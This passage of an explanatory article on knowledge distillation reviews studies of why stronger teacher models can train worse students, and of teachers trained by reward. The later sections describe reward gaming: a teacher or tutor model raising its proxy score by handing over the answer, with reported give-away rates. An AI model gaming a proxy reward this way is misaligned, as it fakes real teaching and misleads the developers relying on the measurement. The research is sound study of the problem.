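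In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about facts using answers it had written itself, rather than human answers that might contain facts new to it. The resulting model made fewer factual errors. As with the driving expert that ignored hidden pedestrians, the better training data relied only on what the learner knew. Supervised training can still add knowledge. The model trained on articles about the disasters of 2025 learned most of them, but its developers had built the training around those facts.

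### Style without accuracy

In early 2023, many developers tried to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning smaller open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. These models looked impressive at first, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

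More careful tests, however, showed that the imitators had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on factual questions and other tasks that the training data did not specifically cover. More imitation data hardly helped, and starting from a larger or better base model helped much more. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which appear in every answer, but not its knowledge. The raters had mostly missed the errors, probably because a fluent answer looks correct to someone who doesn't check it.

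Imitation can improve accuracy, even in the paper's own experiments, where the imitators got better at factual questions after training on many examples of that kind. Imitation later produced much larger gains in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them with the reasoning written out. One with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size and origin trained by reinforcement learning instead.

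These students had stronger base models than the imitators of 2023 and far more data suited to the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasoning. But the reasoning should help, because each step in a worked solution follows from the question and the earlier steps, all of which the student can see. A poet's birthplace can't be worked out from the question, so a student that has never come across it can only copy the teacher's confidence in naming the town.

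## Why a stronger model can be a worse teacher

A student may be unable to learn from a worked solution even if it shows every step. Suppose a barista can make a coffee in 20 seconds with a quick flick of the wrist, or in 30 seconds with a plainer method. A full cup earns 10 points, a spilled cup loses 2, and each second subtracts 0.1. The barista never spills, so the quick method earns 8 points and the plain one 7. A coffee robot with a less precise arm spills half its cups with the quick method and 5% with the plain one, so it averages 2 points with the quick method and 6.4 with the plain one. The robot would do better copying a less skilled barista who knew only the plain method.

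An arm that can't make the movement is a case of too little capacity. Researchers have also proposed that a stronger teacher's demonstrations can be too uniform, too improbable for the learner, or in a format that doesn't suit it. A learner with too little capacity needs an easier task or a bigger network, but one that has seen too little variety may only need more varied examples from the same teacher.

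### Skilled players as demonstrators

Seita and colleagues trained one program on each of nine Atari games and saved 23 copies of it during training, from near-beginner to expert, to use as demonstrators. A new learner then practised the game, taking half of its training examples from its own play and half from recordings of a saved copy.

One method always used the highest-scoring copy as the demonstrator. Four others found the copy whose score was closest to the learner's and used the one 0, 2, 5 or 10 places later, so the demonstrator improved as the learner did. The last method picked at random among the copies that were better than the learner. Always using the highest-scoring copy did not give the best average reward in any of the nine games. Staying ten places ahead gave the best average reward in four games, staying five ahead in three, and picking at random in two.

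This tally is weak evidence by itself. If all six methods were equally good, each would still have a 19% chance of winning no games, and Seita and colleagues ran each method only twice per game. In the learning curves, the highest-scoring copy also trails another method in almost every game, but its learners had a disadvantage unrelated to its skill. They used the same roughly 250,000 recorded steps throughout, while the other learners got new recordings whenever their demonstrator changed.

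In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the strongest programs often got stuck hitting the ball around the same loop without reaching the last few bricks, so their recordings contained many scenes of little use to a beginner. In Pong, the learner that stayed two places ahead did about as well as the one with the best demonstrator, even though its first demonstrator was losing heavily.

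The role of variety is clearer in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019). The researchers simulated a robot that wipes a table and has to move a cup out of the way. The robot can finish by a short route or a longer one. After training 100 robots by reinforcement learning, they picked out a specialist that nearly always took the short route and an all-rounder that had used both routes about equally. The specialist had earned more reward, averaging 0.11 points per attempt, compared with just under zero for the all-rounder.

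Each of the two then advised 100 new learners, suggesting an action about a quarter of the time. The specialist's learners did only slightly better than learners without a teacher, while the all-rounder's learned faster and earned more. The specialist had never been in some of the situations its learners got into, so it had no basis for advice there. Its actions were not too difficult for the learners, which were the same kind of robot as the specialist.

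When Cruz and colleagues made 5% of the advice wrong, the learners did about as well as with perfect advice, but when 20% was wrong, they did about as well as without any advice. The comparison of teachers involved only one specialist and one all-rounder, in a task with 53 states, so it shows that the best performer can be a poor adviser, but not how often this happens.

### Large models as authors of training answers

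Developers of small language models often have a large one write the training answers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the largest model writes the best training answers. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and fine-tuned five small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. An automatic judge then compared the fine-tuned models' replies with those of a reference model.

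Within a family of models, the larger author often trained the worse student. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was a better author than the 27-billion version for almost all students, and Meta's 70-billion Llama 3.1 was better than the 405-billion version. But the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, was one of the two best authors overall. The table gives results for the four-billion-parameter student on a second set of 100,000 instructions, scored as the average of two win rates against reference models.

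| Author of the answers | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 16.15% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 14.90% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 13.17% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.05% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.91% |
| GPT-4 | 5.72% |

GPT-4 came last as a teacher, and Xu and colleagues suspect the format of its answers was the reason. Its answers were shorter, and automatic judges tend to prefer longer ones. Length may not fully explain the result, because GPT-4's student also came last on the one win rate that corrects for length.

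To explain the other results, Xu and colleagues propose that a good author must be compatible with the student. They compare a large model's answers to a university textbook in a primary school. They measure compatibility by the student's loss on the answers before training, which is the average of $-\log p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to a token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. A score that combined this loss with the quality of the answers predicted the best authors better than almost all the alternatives they tried. In line with this idea, the untuned Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters learned best from answers written by its own chat version.

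Reasoning seems to follow the same pattern. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with up to three billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from larger teachers. These models learned significantly better from a mixture of long and short solutions, or of solutions from larger and smaller teachers, than from either kind alone. A mixture is both easier and more varied than long solutions alone, so either difference could explain the result.

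An improbable answer could do harm because it changes the student so much. A language model computes a score $z$ for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the training answer contains a token to which the student gives probability $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Training on a token pushes up its logit in proportion to one minus the probability the student gave it, so the push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. An answer full of improbable tokens therefore causes large changes in the student's parameters, and those changes also affect its other answers. But a student learns almost nothing from an answer it was already nearly certain to write, so the most probable answers aren't ideal either.

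### Predicting which teacher will suit a student

The student's reaction to a few answers can help to predict how well a teacher will train it. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, propose a score called GRACE, which a program computes before any training takes place:

1. The teacher answers 512 of the training questions, four times each.
2. For each answer, the program computes the student's gradient, which describes how each parameter would have to change to make the answer more probable. It doesn't apply these changes.
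3. It compresses each gradient to 512 numbers and adjusts its size for the length of the answer, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients per token.
4. It divides the questions into ten groups and compares the gradients in each group with those in the other nine. A gradient counts for more if it points in a direction that is rare in the other groups.

For one group, the score is approximately

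$$\sum_j \frac{s_j}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the average squared size of the group's gradients along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the share of the other groups' gradients, all scaled to the same length, that points in that direction. GRACE averages the result over the ten groups, and a low score is good.

Suppose there are only two directions. One teacher's answers push the student half the time in one direction and half the time in the other, with a squared size of 1.8. Then $s_j$ is 0.9 and $\lambda_j$ is 0.5 for both directions, and the score is 3.6. Nine in ten of a second teacher's answers push in the first direction, with a squared size of 1, and the rest push in the second, with a squared size of 9. Both values of $s_j$ are still 0.9, but $\lambda_j$ is 0.9 for the first direction and 0.1 for the second, so the score is 10. The second teacher's occasional odd answers would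 change the student a lot, in a direction that the rest of its answers barely train.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested GRACE with 15 teachers, each at eight temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words). Every teacher wrote 16 answers to each training question. For a one-billion-parameter Llama student learning school mathematics, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the student's final accuracy, compared with 0.44 for the student's initial loss and 0.11 for the teacher's own accuracy.

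The most accurate teacher, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, produced a student that scored 44.5%, 7.7 percentage points below the best student. The teacher chosen using GRACE produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. GRACE worked less well with a three-billion-parameter student on harder problems. There, the teacher chosen using GRACE produced a student 3.9 points below the best, compared with 5.9 points for the most accurate teacher.

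These results complicate the idea of compatibility. The Llama student learned better from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher, so a shared model family is not a reliable guide to which teacher will work best. The Gemma 2 models, whose answers had worked well as training data for Xu and colleagues, were poor teachers of mathematics, apparently because their solutions were extremely brief. Matching the student's style is not enough either. A student trained on its own answers reached only 4%, because its answers before training were close to random.

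The temperature results are the most direct evidence about variety, because the teacher stays the same. The student's accuracy rose with temperature up to a point and then fell, peaking at 0.8 for a Qwen teacher with three billion parameters and at 0.4 for one with 1.5 billion. Raising the temperature makes the teacher's answers more varied but also adds errors, and the larger teacher's temperature could presumably go higher before the errors outweighed the benefit.

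GRACE can't show why a teacher is unsuitable, because it combines difficulty, variety and quality in one number. It can also be misleading. A teacher that repeats itself would score well, because repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients. On science questions, some teachers with extremely bad scores still trained strong students.

### Weaker teachers and overtrained ones

A teacher's answers differ from another's in length, style and difficulty all at once. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, avoided this by studying pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the text is the same whichever teacher is used. The teacher only supplies probabilities for the next token. If the text reads "the barista poured the coffee", for instance, the teacher might give "coffee" 60%, "milk" 25% and "water" 10%. The student learns from both sources by minimising

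$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, S)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the word in the text, the second term is the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the teacher.

The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Lu and Liu paired it with 24 teachers of four sizes, each trained on one of six amounts of text. For every pair, they tried six values of $\alpha$ and reported the best. The table shows the improvement on 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning over the same student trained without a teacher.

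| Teacher's training text (tokens) | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

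A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, helped slightly even though it was smaller than the student and trained on less text. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed also helped slightly. A teacher can be useful here without knowing more than the student, because its probabilities indicate which other words would have been reasonable, while the text gives only one. Weak teachers worked best with a low $\alpha$, which let the text correct their mistakes.

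At the other end of the table, the eight-billion-parameter teacher helped most after training on 30 billion tokens, when it improved the student's score by 4.3%, compared with 2.8% after 300 billion. These gains are relative to a student that scored 40.1% without a teacher, so the decline is only about 0.6 percentage points, on a measure that Lu and Liu describe as noisy. The student's improvement at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text fell similarly, from 8.9% with the teacher trained on 100 billion tokens to 7.2% with the one trained on 300 billion.

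A teacher's larger size alone did not cause this harm. In another experiment, teachers and students of all four sizes trained on 50 billion tokens each. Every teacher larger than its student helped more than a teacher of the student's own size, on all three of the paper's measures. But the largest teacher wasn't always the best. The smallest student improved by 2.7% on the knowledge and reasoning tests with the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and by 1.9% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

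### Too small to copy, or too slow

A small student may learn less from a very strong teacher because it lacks the capacity to match that teacher, or because it needs longer training. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish these explanations with an experiment on CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Five teachers trained small students on the same collection of captioned pictures.

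The smallest student, with 5.5 million parameters, scored 36.6% on ImageNet, a test of naming the objects in photographs, after learning from a CLIP teacher with 86 million parameters. It scored 34.6% with a CLIP teacher of 304 million parameters and 25.3% with SigLIP, a teacher of 428 million. Yet SigLIP was the best of the five teachers when Tuchinda and colleagues connected each of them to a small language model and asked questions about pictures. The students scored between 30.3% and 31.3% on such questions, and neither larger nor smaller teachers gave them a clear advantage.

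Tuchinda and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations of the same pictures. On ImageNet, the student's representations were closer to the smaller CLIP teacher's (0.785, where 1 is a perfect match) than to the larger one's (0.684). They take this as a sign that a small network can't reproduce the richer representations of a large one.

However, training the student three times as long with the 304-million-parameter teachers raised its ImageNet accuracy above 40%, higher than it had reached with any teacher in the standard time. The student therefore had the capacity to do better but needed more training. The smaller teachers might also have produced better students with more time, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Longer training did not improve the student's answers to questions about pictures.

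The training objective also affected which teacher was better. Of two teachers from another series, DFN, the smaller trained the better student under the standard objective, by 2.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but the larger did so by 4.8 points when the objective was KL divergence alone. The smaller CLIP teacher beat the larger one under all four objectives tested, so the choice of objective doesn't explain every case, but it may be the cause of some apparent limits of the student.

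### Compatible habits and new abilities

A stronger teacher can fail even in on-policy distillation, where it scores each token of the student's own attempts and so writes no answers that could be too difficult for the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics with two different teachers. One was a copy of the student that had received further reinforcement learning, and the student made up more than 80% of the difference between them. The other, a seven-billion-parameter model from the student's own series, was slightly more accurate than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve at all with it.

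Li and colleagues conclude that two conditions have to hold. The first is that teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking. They measure this by listing the tokens each model rates most likely at every point in the student's answer and calculating how much the two lists overlap. In one test, they trained an untuned student with 1.7 billion parameters using each of two four-billion-parameter teachers with roughly equal accuracy. The student learned more from the teacher whose list overlapped more with its own at the start. The other teacher's overlap caught up during training, but the accuracy of the student it taught did not.

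Second, the teacher must have an ability that the student's training didn't already cover. The seven-billion-parameter teacher that had failed became much more effective after further reinforcement learning, although its size and general habits stayed the same. A similar comparison with Qwen models gave the same result.

Li and colleagues then reversed the first experiment. They took the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its earlier self as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained. When they used the seven-billion-parameter model as the teacher instead, the student fell back to almost the same level, even though this teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. The two teachers were practically interchangeable for the student, having learned from the same data in the same way, although the larger one performed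 better.

Li and colleagues can measure the overlap in likely tokens before training, but they have no such measure for new ability. They infer it from how the teacher was trained and from whether distillation works, so the second condition is hard to use for prediction. The failed teacher's signal still contained useful information, since it gave a correct solution a higher average score than an incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that the pushes on individual tokens partly cancelled each other out, but they haven't tested this.

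Demonstrations can repair a poor match between teacher and student. Li and colleagues had a four-billion-parameter teacher write 200,000 solutions, trained the untuned 1.7-billion-parameter student to copy them, and then switched to on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other questions. This student began the second stage with much more overlap with the teacher than a student that had skipped the copying, and it stayed ahead. Thinking Machines Lab recommends the same order. Part of the advantage must come from the 200,000 extra solutions, though, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of a better match.

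Li and colleagues also tested a small change in format. They kept the teacher, student and mathematics problems the same, but replaced the instruction about how to present the answer with the one the teacher had seen in its own training. The student became more accurate on all three tests. Because nothing else changed, this is the clearest evidence that a mismatched format can hold a student back. Using the questions on which the teacher had trained also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other questions.

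Even a suitable teacher becomes less useful late in a long answer. Training worked best when Li and colleagues limited answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. They also had the teacher take over unfinished solutions from the student. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens the gain was only 2 points, and by then the teacher was working from text quite unlike its own.

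### How often stronger teachers help

Much of the evidence still favours strong teachers. The best teacher in Xu and colleagues' table was a model with 72 billion parameters. In the pretraining study, the largest teacher helped more than the smallest at every amount of training. The reinforcement learning that made Li and colleagues' models stronger also made them better teachers. DeepSeek-R1's students also learned a great deal of mathematics from it, although it was much larger than they were.

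Better answers also help when the same model writes them all. Xu and colleagues had one Gemma model write five answers to each instruction and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. The four-billion-parameter student scored 13.9% after training on the best answers and 12.0% after training on the worst. The paradox therefore concerns the choice between teacher models, whose answers differ in much more than quality.

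Researchers can attribute a result to the teacher's strength only if they control for other differences. The language-model studies vary in how well they do this.

| Study | Amount of training data | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Same instructions, one answer to each | Differs between teachers |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Same questions, 16 answers to each | Differs between teachers |
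| Lu and Liu | Same 50 billion tokens in the main experiment | Identical text for all teachers |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Same questions within each comparison of teachers | Student writes the answers, so length can change during training |

Only Lu and Liu hold the style and length of the teachers' answers fixed, and they found that an overly strong teacher lowered the student's scores on the knowledge and reasoning tests by a fraction of a percentage point. Panigrahi and colleagues found that the most accurate teacher's student scored 7.7 points below the best teacher's student, but their teachers also differed in style and length. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but some of the harm attributed to strong teachers probably comes from the way they write. A developer can change that by asking for longer, shorter or more varied answers before giving up on the teacher.

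## Training a model to teach

Developers usually train a model to solve problems, then use it as a teacher. They could instead reward the teacher for how much its student improves. The reward would be $J(\pi_D)$, the average score of a student trained on the teacher's output $D$. The teacher would then get no reward for a correct solution that the student can't follow, but it could get a high reward for explaining well a solution it couldn't have found itself.

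Computing this reward directly would mean training a new student for every output that needs a score. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) scored about 128,000 explanations while training one teacher, so they needed a quicker measurement to use instead. Other researchers have substituted different measurements for the same reason. This is risky because reinforcement learning reinforces any output that raises the measurement, and the easiest way to raise it is often to give the student the answer.

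### Explaining a solution instead of finding one

Cetin and colleagues trained models called Reinforcement-Learned Teachers (RLTs). An RLT receives a question and its correct solution, and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other. Sakana AI, the Japanese company where the three researchers work, contrasts this with the usual practice of "teaching by solving". Because it is given the solution, a small model can explain problems that it couldn't solve. It also gets a useful score for every attempt, so it doesn't need the early successes that ordinary reinforcement learning depends on.

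The training works like this:

1. The teacher writes 64 explanations for a question whose solution it can see.
2. A program places each explanation between the question and the solution, as if the student had written it while thinking.
3. The student model computes how probable it finds each token of the explanation and the solution. It writes nothing, and its parameters don't change.
4. The program turns these probabilities into a reward, and reinforcement learning makes the better explanations more probable.

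After training, the teacher writes explanations for a whole set of questions, and new students learn by copying them.

Write $q$ for the question, $s$ for the solution, $t$ for the explanation, $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher. The reward is

$$r = \operatorname{avg}\,\log S(s \mid t, q) + \alpha \min\, \log S(s \mid t, q) \;-\; \lambda\,\big[\operatorname{avg}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \alpha \max\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big]$$

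The first two terms measure how probable the solution is under the student model, given the explanation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence at each token of the explanation between the teacher, which is given the solution, and the student, which is given only the question and the explanation so far. The averages, the minimum and the maximum are over tokens. Cetin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 0.01.

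The first part of the formula alone would reward a teacher for repeating the answer. Suppose the answer to a competition problem is 204 (all numbers here are invented). After a good explanation, the student gives 204 a probability of 0.9, which has a logarithm of −0.11. After the five-token explanation "The answer is 204.", the student gives it a probability of 0.99, which has a logarithm of −0.01 and so would earn a higher reward.

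The second part of the score reverses the ranking. A student that has seen only the question might give the token 204 a probability of 0.001, while the teacher gives it a probability of about 1. The divergence at that token is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, or about 1.4 averaged over the five tokens, so the bare answer scores about $-0.01 - 3 \times 1.4 \approx -4.2$. If the good explanation has an average divergence of 0.1, it scores about −0.4.

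The maximum stops a teacher from hiding one impossible leap in a long explanation. In an explanation of 1,000 tokens, a leap of 6.9 adds only 0.007 to the average divergence, but 0.069 through the maximum. Some teachers still produced repetitive or overlong explanations when the parts of the reward were not properly balanced.

### A small teacher against a large one

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher model with 7 billion parameters, had it explain about 17,000 math and coding problems, and trained student models on its explanations. For comparison, other students trained on solutions to the same problems by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Another company, Bespoke Labs, had collected those solutions and cleaned them up with another model. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, MATH 500 (500 competition problems), and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions).

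| Student | Trained on | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Nothing further | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | RLT's explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion | Nothing further | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
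| 32 billion | RLT's explanations | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

The RLT's students scored slightly higher on all three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and GPQA Diamond has 198. Each student answered each AIME problem once, so the gain there is a single problem for both sizes of student. Over the three tests together, the smaller student answered 14 more of 728 questions correctly and the larger one 6 more. On a coding test, the smaller student scored 34.6% and its counterpart 36.1%. These results suggest that the small teacher is about as good as DeepSeek-R1, with roughly a hundredth of the parameters, but they don't establish that it is better.

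The small teacher also depended partly on the large one. Before the reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the small teacher on examples from the DeepSeek-R1 collection, and they used a student model that Bespoke Labs had trained on that collection to judge its explanations.

Another experiment tested the reward. Before any reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for each problem. Cetin and colleagues ranked them by reward and trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all those ranked second, and so on. The correlation between the ranks and the students' scores was above 0.89. The student trained on the top-ranked explanations made 90% of the gain that DeepSeek-R1's solutions produced. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by generating several explanations for each problem and keeping the best, without training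 the teacher to write better ones.

To test whether the usual reward for correct answers would produce an equally good teacher, Cetin and colleagues used it to train another model of the same size, then trained a new student on that model's solutions. All students then went through reinforcement learning. The student that had copied the ordinary teacher averaged 38.6%, less than the 40.8% of a student that had copied nothing. It reached 43.9% when GPT-4.1 mini had first tidied the solutions, and the RLT's student reached 50.5%. The gap is large, but the reward was not the only difference between the two teachers. The RLT also had the earlier examples from DeepSeek-R1 and was given each problem's solution in its input.

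Explaining may also carry over to new tasks better than solving does. The teacher wrote explanations for a game it had not been trained on, in which a player combines given numbers to hit a target. Students trained to imitate those explanations did better than a model trained on the game with reinforcement learning.

### Continuing from a student's half-finished attempt

An RLT writes its explanation from scratch, so it never encounters a student's mistakes. But in on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student wrote. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues tested how well teachers handle such text. They cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter student's attempts after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had 4-billion-parameter teachers finish them. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems.

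| Teacher | Solving alone | Continuing the student's attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.80% | 53.66% | 4.14 points |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60% | 54.15% | 7.45 points |
| After practice on the student's attempts | 60.20% | 56.70% | 3.50 points |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving problems alone but only 0.5 points better at continuing from the student's work. The teacher in the last row was trained to continue from unfinished attempts. It received a question and an attempt, but not the reference answer. It could not delete or rewrite the attempt, and it earned 1 point if its continuation ended in the right answer and 0 otherwise. Compared with the teacher given ordinary training, it was slightly worse at solving problems alone but better at continuing, especially when the student had already written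 60% or 80% of the attempt.

Ma and colleagues call their full method Prep-OPD. It prepares the teacher in this way and then uses it to train the student by on-policy distillation, with an addition from an earlier method called Relay-OPD. While the student is writing, the teacher takes over at points where it would most likely continue with a word that signals reconsideration, such as "wait", but no such word is among the student's five most likely tokens. The teacher writes a passage of limited length, and then the student continues. The training signal covers the whole text, including the teacher's passages.

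The student's accuracy was 22.51% before training. It rose to 39.37% with standard on-policy distillation, 45.35% with Relay-OPD (the best rival method) and 47.65% with Prep-OPD. Prep-OPD's 8.28-point lead over the standard method reflects the combined effect of the prepared teacher and the takeovers, which Ma and colleagues also tested separately.

| Teacher | Student's accuracy, teacher only scores tokens | Student's accuracy, teacher also takes over |
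|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| After practice on the student's attempts | 41.26% | 47.65% |

The takeovers account for about 6 of the 8.28 points and the preparation for about 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher clearly better at mathematics but did not help its students. This result doesn't hold for every pair of models, since further reinforcement learning made a teacher more effective in Li and colleagues' experiments on compatible teachers.

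A prepared teacher can help by writing better passages or by scoring the text better. When Ma and colleagues used it only to write the passages and left the scoring to the teacher with ordinary training, the student reached 46.67%. Using it for both jobs added another point. They repeated the comparison with Relay-OPD for three random seeds, and Prep-OPD scored higher each time, averaging 47.37% to Relay-OPD's 45.17%. The repeat runs covered only these two methods, so the gain from preparation without takeovers is less certain. Replacing the ordinary teacher with the prepared one also improved two other versions of on-policy distillation, by 2.0 and 1.8 points.

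The students in Prep-OPD train on the teacher's passages as well as their own. That may matter because a student that practises finishing good beginnings doesn't necessarily learn to write them. In an earlier method called POPE, the teacher writes the beginning of a solution and the student finishes it. *PIVOT* (2026) reports that POPE gave limited gains, even when the beginnings came from correct solutions.

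### Correct solutions that the student could have written

A teacher could also learn to write complete solutions that suit the student. In *Pedagogical RL* (2026), Chakraborty, Ziems and colleagues have a model teach itself using privileged information, such as a reference solution. According to the online primer *Knowledge Distillation*, such a teacher's solutions must be both correct and learnable for the student.

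Adhinarta (2026), in *Good teachers don’t cheat*, treats the method as a reward for correct solutions with a penalty for distance from the student, and works out what the ideal teacher would do. Let $g$ be the teacher, $z$ the privileged information, $S$ the student before training and $R$ the reward for a correct solution. The teacher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(\cdot \mid x, z)\,\|\,S(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

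and the best possible teacher is

$$g^*(y \mid x, z) \;\propto\; S(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $z$, so a perfectly trained teacher behaves as if it had never been given the privileged information, which only made the training easier. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the teacher approaches the student with its wrong answers removed, which is the ideal Chakraborty and colleagues propose. They then train the student to copy the teacher's solutions, which they argue takes fewer samples than on-policy distillation.

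For example, suppose a student solves a problem by one method 3% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and by writing the correct answer without any working once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise gets it wrong. The ideal teacher uses the first method about three quarters of the time, the second about a quarter, and the bare answer about once in 4,000. A teacher that always gave the bare answer would be right just as often, but its distance from the student would be $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ instead of $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$. With $R = 1$ for a correct solution and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal teacher scores 0.68 and the bare-answer teacher scores −0.15.

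This mathematical argument comes from a personal blog and describes the result of perfect training. A real teacher may fall well short of that and still rely on the answer. The approach also fails if the student has no chance of writing a correct solution, because $S(y \mid x)$ is then zero for every correct solution and the ideal teacher has nothing to teach. Adhinarta suggests that common forms of self-distillation are unstable because nobody trains the teacher this way before the student starts to learn from it.

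Privileged information can make a teacher useless even if the teacher never reveals an answer. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a student that writes a string of zeros and ones at random and succeeds only if all the digits are the same. With ten digits, it succeeds on average twice in 1,024 tries. The teacher looks at the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position. A teacher that followed its own recommendations would always succeed, but the student can't see the last digit while writing the earlier ones. Over many attempts, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often after any given beginning, so the student keeps choosing at random.

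The student learns only an average, as in the lighthouse example. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) therefore judges a teacher by the change it causes in the student rather than by how well it performs with the privileged information. A teacher passes if its signal pushes the student's parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the student's own average reward would. The teacher in the *PAST* example fails because its average push is zero. One way to build a teacher that passes is to multiply the student's probability for each token by a factor that grows exponentially with the expected reward after that token.

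### When giving the answer scores as well as teaching

A tutor should not simply give pupils the solution, but rewarding the tutor for a pupil's progress may encourage it to do so. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) examined this problem with language models as tutors and an eight-billion-parameter model as the simulated pupil. An earlier method, TutorRL, tested the pupil on the problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in view. The tutor could earn the full reward by stating the answer, so the designers had to add a penalty for doing so and tune its size.

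Macina and colleagues changed the test in two ways. The pupil gets a new problem, with different numbers or a different story but the same method of solution. The program also hides everything that the tutor wrote, so the pupil has only its own half of the conversation, like a student who may take only their own notes into an exam. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the share of 16 attempts that the pupil gets right without a conversation and $p_{\text{post}}$ the share after one, the learning gain is

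$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

when the pupil has improved. A pupil that goes from 20% to 40% has a gain of 0.25, because it has closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. The pupil's parameters stay the same throughout, so "learning" here means doing better with its notes than without them.

Another language model also checks whether the tutor states something false or hands over the solution. If it does either, the tutor gets a fixed penalty in place of the learning gain. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with four billion parameters under these rules, then others with one rule removed. A separate scoring model compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers in recorded conversations.

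| Training | Learning gain | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution | Replies preferred to the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the rules | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

(The 13% is unreliable, because many conversations in that version broke off early.)

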